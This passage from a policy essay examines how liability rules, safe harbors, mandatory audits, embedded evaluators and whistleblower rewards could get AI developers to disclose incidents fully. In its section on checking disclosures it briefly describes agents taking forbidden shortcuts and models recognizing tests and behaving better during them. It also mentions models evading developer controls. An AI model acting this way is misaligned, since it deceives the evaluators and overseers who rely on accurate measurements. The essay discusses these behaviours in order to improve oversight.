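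A use restriction, which in this example also applies in private lawsuits, would keep the report out of evidence. The company could still sue and request the original logs, but only if someone tells it what happened. The example assumes that the company has an 80% chance of proving its case without the report and is certain to win with it. Civil immunity would bar the claim completely if the developer publishes a full account.

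| What the developer does | Victim recovers on average | Developer pays on average | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing, nine times out of ten |
| Reports under a use restriction; victim not told | $2 million | $2 million | An account without names, if the agency publishes one |
| Reports under a use restriction; victim told | $16 million | $16 million | The agency's account, and any evidence heard in court |
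| Reports under civil immunity | $0 | $0 | The full account the law requires, but nothing from a lawsuit |
| Reports with no protection | $20 million | $20 million | The report, and any evidence heard in court |

Only civil immunity makes the developer clearly better off for reporting, but the victim loses an average of $2 million and any chance of recovering the full $20 million. Under the confidential use restriction, reporting costs the developer the same as silence, so even a small reward could persuade it to report. The costs are equal only because the report is kept from the victim. If the victim has to be told, reporting costs the developer $14 million more than silence.

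The immunity in this example is broader than in the earlier hypothetical case, where it removed only the lawsuit costs that a report would add. Here it also removes the $2 million the developer would expect to pay if it stayed silent. The developer would still stay silent if publicity would cost it more than $2 million in lost business.

Immunity might still do more good than harm if other developers learned enough from the reports. Suppose five of them used the report of this incident to fix the same flaw, and each had a 5% chance of a similar $20 million incident. That would prevent $5 million of damage on average. But a developer that expected immunity would no longer buy even the safeguards that cost less than $200,000, and each one it dropped could add $2 million a year in expected damage. The net effect depends on how many safeguards developers would drop and how much their rivals could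 learn, and neither is known.

### Four ways to limit the loss

The usual reply to the deterrence objection is to protect the report but not the conduct. The table shows where this works. A report can hurt a developer by identifying it to the victim and by supplying evidence. A use restriction, which limits how the report can be used in court, addresses only the evidence. That is enough when the victim already knows which company's agent was responsible, since an honest explanation then adds little to the developer's exposure. The restriction also suits near misses, which have no victim. It does not get developers to reveal harm that nobody has traced to them.

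A legislature could reduce damages instead of abolishing them. If Kaplow and Shavell's rule for fines also holds for damages, a developer with a 10% chance of discovery should be willing to report if it then owes 10% of the damages, or $2 million in the example. It pays the same on average as it would by staying silent, so it has just as much reason to take care. The victim receives $2 million for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance at $20 million, and the public learns what happened. This is fairer than immunity, but it still leaves the victim with $18 million in uncompensated losses, which a public fund could cover.

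A cap on damages resembles this discount but affects only large claims. The main American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for radiation damage from a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that it lets victims receive money quickly but does nothing to limit the damage itself. With a cap of $500 million, the city in the water-system example would recover $500 million of its $1.1 billion instead of nothing. But a developer would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $500 million one.

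Lawmakers could also respond by withholding protection from developers that were reckless or concealed what they knew. Most AI immunity proposals already exclude recklessness. A law could treat concealment more severely by multiplying the damages. If the developer in the example owed ten times the damage for hiding the incident, hiding it would cost an average of $20 million, the same as reporting it and paying in full. A slightly larger multiple would make reporting cheaper. Victims could then recover all their losses, and the developer would again have reason to spend up to $2 million on the safeguard.

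Such a rule has to separate concealment from ignorance. No one at Anthropic noticed its model's false murder tip for 72 days, so the company was not concealing it during that time. But if the multiple applies only to developers that know about an incident, a developer might search its logs less to avoid finding out. A legislature could limit this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the records, as the model product liability bill partly does. A tenfold award for a very large disaster could also exceed everything the developer owns, and the threat of it would then be a much weaker deterrent.

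Requiring developers to carry insurance would give victims a source of money even if a developer went bankrupt. Insurers could also ask for test results and incident records before setting a price. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear operators which found that thoroughly documenting safety practices can reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. But with only a few frontier developers and no history of large claims, insurers would struggle to tell which practices deserve a lower premium.

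Insurers would also keep most of what they learned private, and they have their own reasons to want a lawsuit to fail. In *Lessons Lost*, Woods and colleagues used interviews to study insurers and lawyers as outside influences on how companies respond to a breach. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance could forbid insurers from denying a claim on the grounds that the developer had promptly reported an incident.

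## How could anyone check that a disclosure is complete and true?

A safe harbor or tax credit rewards a developer for filing a report, but the developer usually knows best what the report leaves out. It chooses which tests to run, which events count as incidents and how to describe them. A bigger reward makes this worse because it also attracts developers that want the benefit without revealing their most damaging information.

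Drug research shows how misleading selective disclosure can be. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with their publication in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% had succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment only 51% of all the trials had. Turner and colleagues could measure this gap only because companies had registered the trials with the FDA, and nobody keeps a similar list of AI evaluations.

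A developer can also describe a result in a way that tells readers little. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence fits the central estimate but leaves out the uncertainty, and readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

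Even a developer that publishes every result may mislead people if its models recognize tests and behave better in them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of its real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer will measure 2% and report it in good faith. Logs of real use avoid some of this error, which is one reason for auditors to ask for them as well as test scores.

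### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Under the proposal, auditors would get more access at higher levels. This access could include a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

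AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

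An auditor's level of access affects what they can check. Anthropic's first search of its logs in 2026 left out a set of transcripts containing a serious incident. An auditor who received only a summary of the search would probably have missed the gap, but one with a full inventory of the company's logs could have compared it with the list of logs searched. If a developer deliberately kept some logs off the inventory, even that auditor might not find out, so no audit available today can guarantee that an incident report is complete.

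Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise, a developer that changes its models every few weeks could use a January certificate to claim a tax credit for the whole year.

They also call for "targeted safe harbors" to protect good-faith auditing and safety research. The protection would apply only if auditors followed established best practices, and it should not create a liability gap, in which nobody is liable for harm. To protect the audited developer too, a legislature could borrow the Audit Policy's conditions of systematic audit, prompt disclosure and correction, and deny relief for bad faith, which might include giving the auditor incomplete logs or ordering a narrow audit to avoid a known problem.

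The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from demand for audits. Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that developers make few structured, standardized claims that an auditor could verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Her objection applies less to incident logs, because an auditor doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to check whether a company searched a given set of transcripts.

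### Evaluators inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the terms.

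A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their respective terms in detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms of Apollo's agreement.

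| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company may have removed from a report | Material in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
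| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other rules on publication | Anthropic has no veto | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | It can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

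METR has the strongest position of the three, but one of Anthropic's redaction categories covers communications protected by attorney-client privilege. A developer that put its lawyers in charge of investigating an incident, as hacked companies often do, could remove the findings from METR's report.

The rule on internal models leaves a bigger gap. Apollo says testing finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce can, however, report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

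Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might reveal an incident that nobody had written up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

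A British parliamentary inquiry has already tested how much outsiders can learn from these arrangements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a broader right than its October terms describe. A House of Commons committee later asked for an unredacted copy of METR's related report on AI research at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, requesting a confidential copy by December 11.

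Byrne argues that commercial secrecy justifies withholding evidence from the public but not from a body that can keep it confidential. A safe harbor could apply that principle by requiring evaluators to send their unredacted findings to a government agency.

For now, developers also decide whether to give outside evaluators any access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September 2026. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has a small staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties. It has also been willing to say that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, which counts against the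 strongest version of this criticism, but an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be tactful.

### When the company stops choosing its auditor

The best evidence on that problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an approved auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

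Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative over two years with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with several changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee;
- independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits;
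- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a violating plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly where they did not depend on the plant for their fee. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction is modest but important because it shows that truthful reports changed what plants did.

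The changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that officially approving auditors is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors were already approved.

Some AI evaluators take payment from the companies they evaluate, and others don't. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either. Anthropic, however, is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government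 funding would be better. Accenture has other clients and could survive without Anthropic, but many of the auditors in Gujarat could also have survived without any one client.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave the problem of developers paying their own evaluators largely in place. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, summarizing Politico's account of the confidential draft, says that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay them, provided this did not affect their independence. An evaluator that found a risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release.

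This duty would improve on the current arrangements because the developer could not redact a warning before the government saw it. But it covers only threats of at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that learned of a hidden near miss would apparently not have to report it to the government. The deadline also starts only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator that wanted to please its client could delay reporting by keeping the assessment open. Congress could fix the payment problem by charging developers a fee and letting the department assign the evaluators.

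Repeat measurements would be harder to use for AI incidents. An engineer can test a chimney again the next day, but a serious AI incident may be a single transcript among hundreds of millions. If an inspector randomly reread 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, they would have about a 1 in 48,000 chance of seeing any particular one. Testing the search itself would make more sense. An auditor could plant 100 invented incidents in the logs without telling the developer which ones. If the search found only 60, it would probably have missed many real incidents too.

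### Researchers with no contract

Outsiders can also expose what a developer leaves out. They cannot read its internal logs, but they can test released models and look for traces of agents on the open internet, as they did with some of the 2026 incidents.

A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may violate its terms of service, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with an independent body or an appeals process to help tell researchers from attackers. Several developers already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary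 security flaws, but research into harmful or biased answers had less protection.

Reporting channels have since multiplied, but their terms differ. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 of them. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Anthropic's channel accepted anonymous reports, but Google's and OpenAI's did not. Google's program for security flaws also excluded one of the four kinds of prompt attack it defined. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

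FLARE-AI is a free form that sends one report to several developers, incident databases and security centers. This should help with flaws that affect many models, because a researcher no longer has to find and fill in a different form for each company. The form has six required questions, and its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It doesn't give the researcher immunity, and a developer's promise can't override criminal law. A researcher who gets a model to produce an illegal image of a child may commit a crime by saving it, whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues built guidance on such cases into the form.

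### Making omissions expensive

A law that rewards disclosure could require a senior executive to sign for its completeness. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the chief executive and finance chief of an American public company to certify its financial reports, and an executive who willfully certifies a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. An AI developer's attestation would work best if it listed every evaluation the developer had started and every set of logs it had searched, because a vague statement that it had disclosed all "significant" incidents would be almost impossible to disprove. If developers also had to register important evaluations before running them, as drug companies register trials, an agency could compare the register with the attestation and ask about missing results.

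The law could also take back the reward from a developer that hid something. In the earlier hypothetical case, if a developer willing to lie had a 10% chance of being caught, it would report only if it stood to lose a reward of more than $199 million. The table shows how far that amount falls as the chance of being caught rises. These figures leave out any loss of business and reputation.

| Chance that someone exposes the omission | Reward the developer must stand to lose |
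|---|---|
| 10% | More than $199 million |
| 25% | More than $66 million |
| 50% | More than $21 million |
| 75% | More than $6 million |

Better detection is therefore a substitute for a very large reward. If a regulator had a 10% chance of discovering the omission, an embedded auditor 30% and an employee 20%, the combined chance would be about 50% if the three were independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a developer that kept an incident out of its logs would hide it from both the regulator and the auditor.

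Loss of legal protection works similarly. A developer that reported three incidents and concealed a fourth could lose its safe harbor for all four. But if applied too strictly, this rule would punish honest corrections. Anthropic would have had a reason to stop searching for cases of unauthorized access if finding its fourth had meant losing protection for the three it had already published. The law could give a developer, say, 30 days to correct its report after finding an omission, and revoke protection only if the developer knowingly left something out.

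Employees are most likely to know about near misses that a developer left out of its disclosure. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but mainly when they report violations or catastrophic dangers. If developers had to sign an attestation that their disclosure was complete to claim a reward, leaving out an incident would be a violation even if the incident harmed nobody. That could extend protection to employees who report omitted near misses.

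Federal law might reward employees who report false disclosures. The IRS generally owes a whistleblower 15% to 30% of what it collects because of a tip, if more than $2 million is in dispute. If an engineer's tip led the IRS to collect $30 million in falsely claimed disclosure credits, the engineer could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. Since 2019, federal law has also barred employers from retaliating against people who report tax violations. The False Claims Act excludes tax claims, but it would apply if the government rewarded disclosure with grants instead of tax credits. It makes a company that lies to obtain federal money liable for three times the government's loss, and lets a private person bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered.

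Either way, the engineer would need to know what the company claimed, and few engineers see their employer's tax return. A law could solve this by requiring the developer to show its attestation, with the list of evaluations and log searches, to the employees who did the work.
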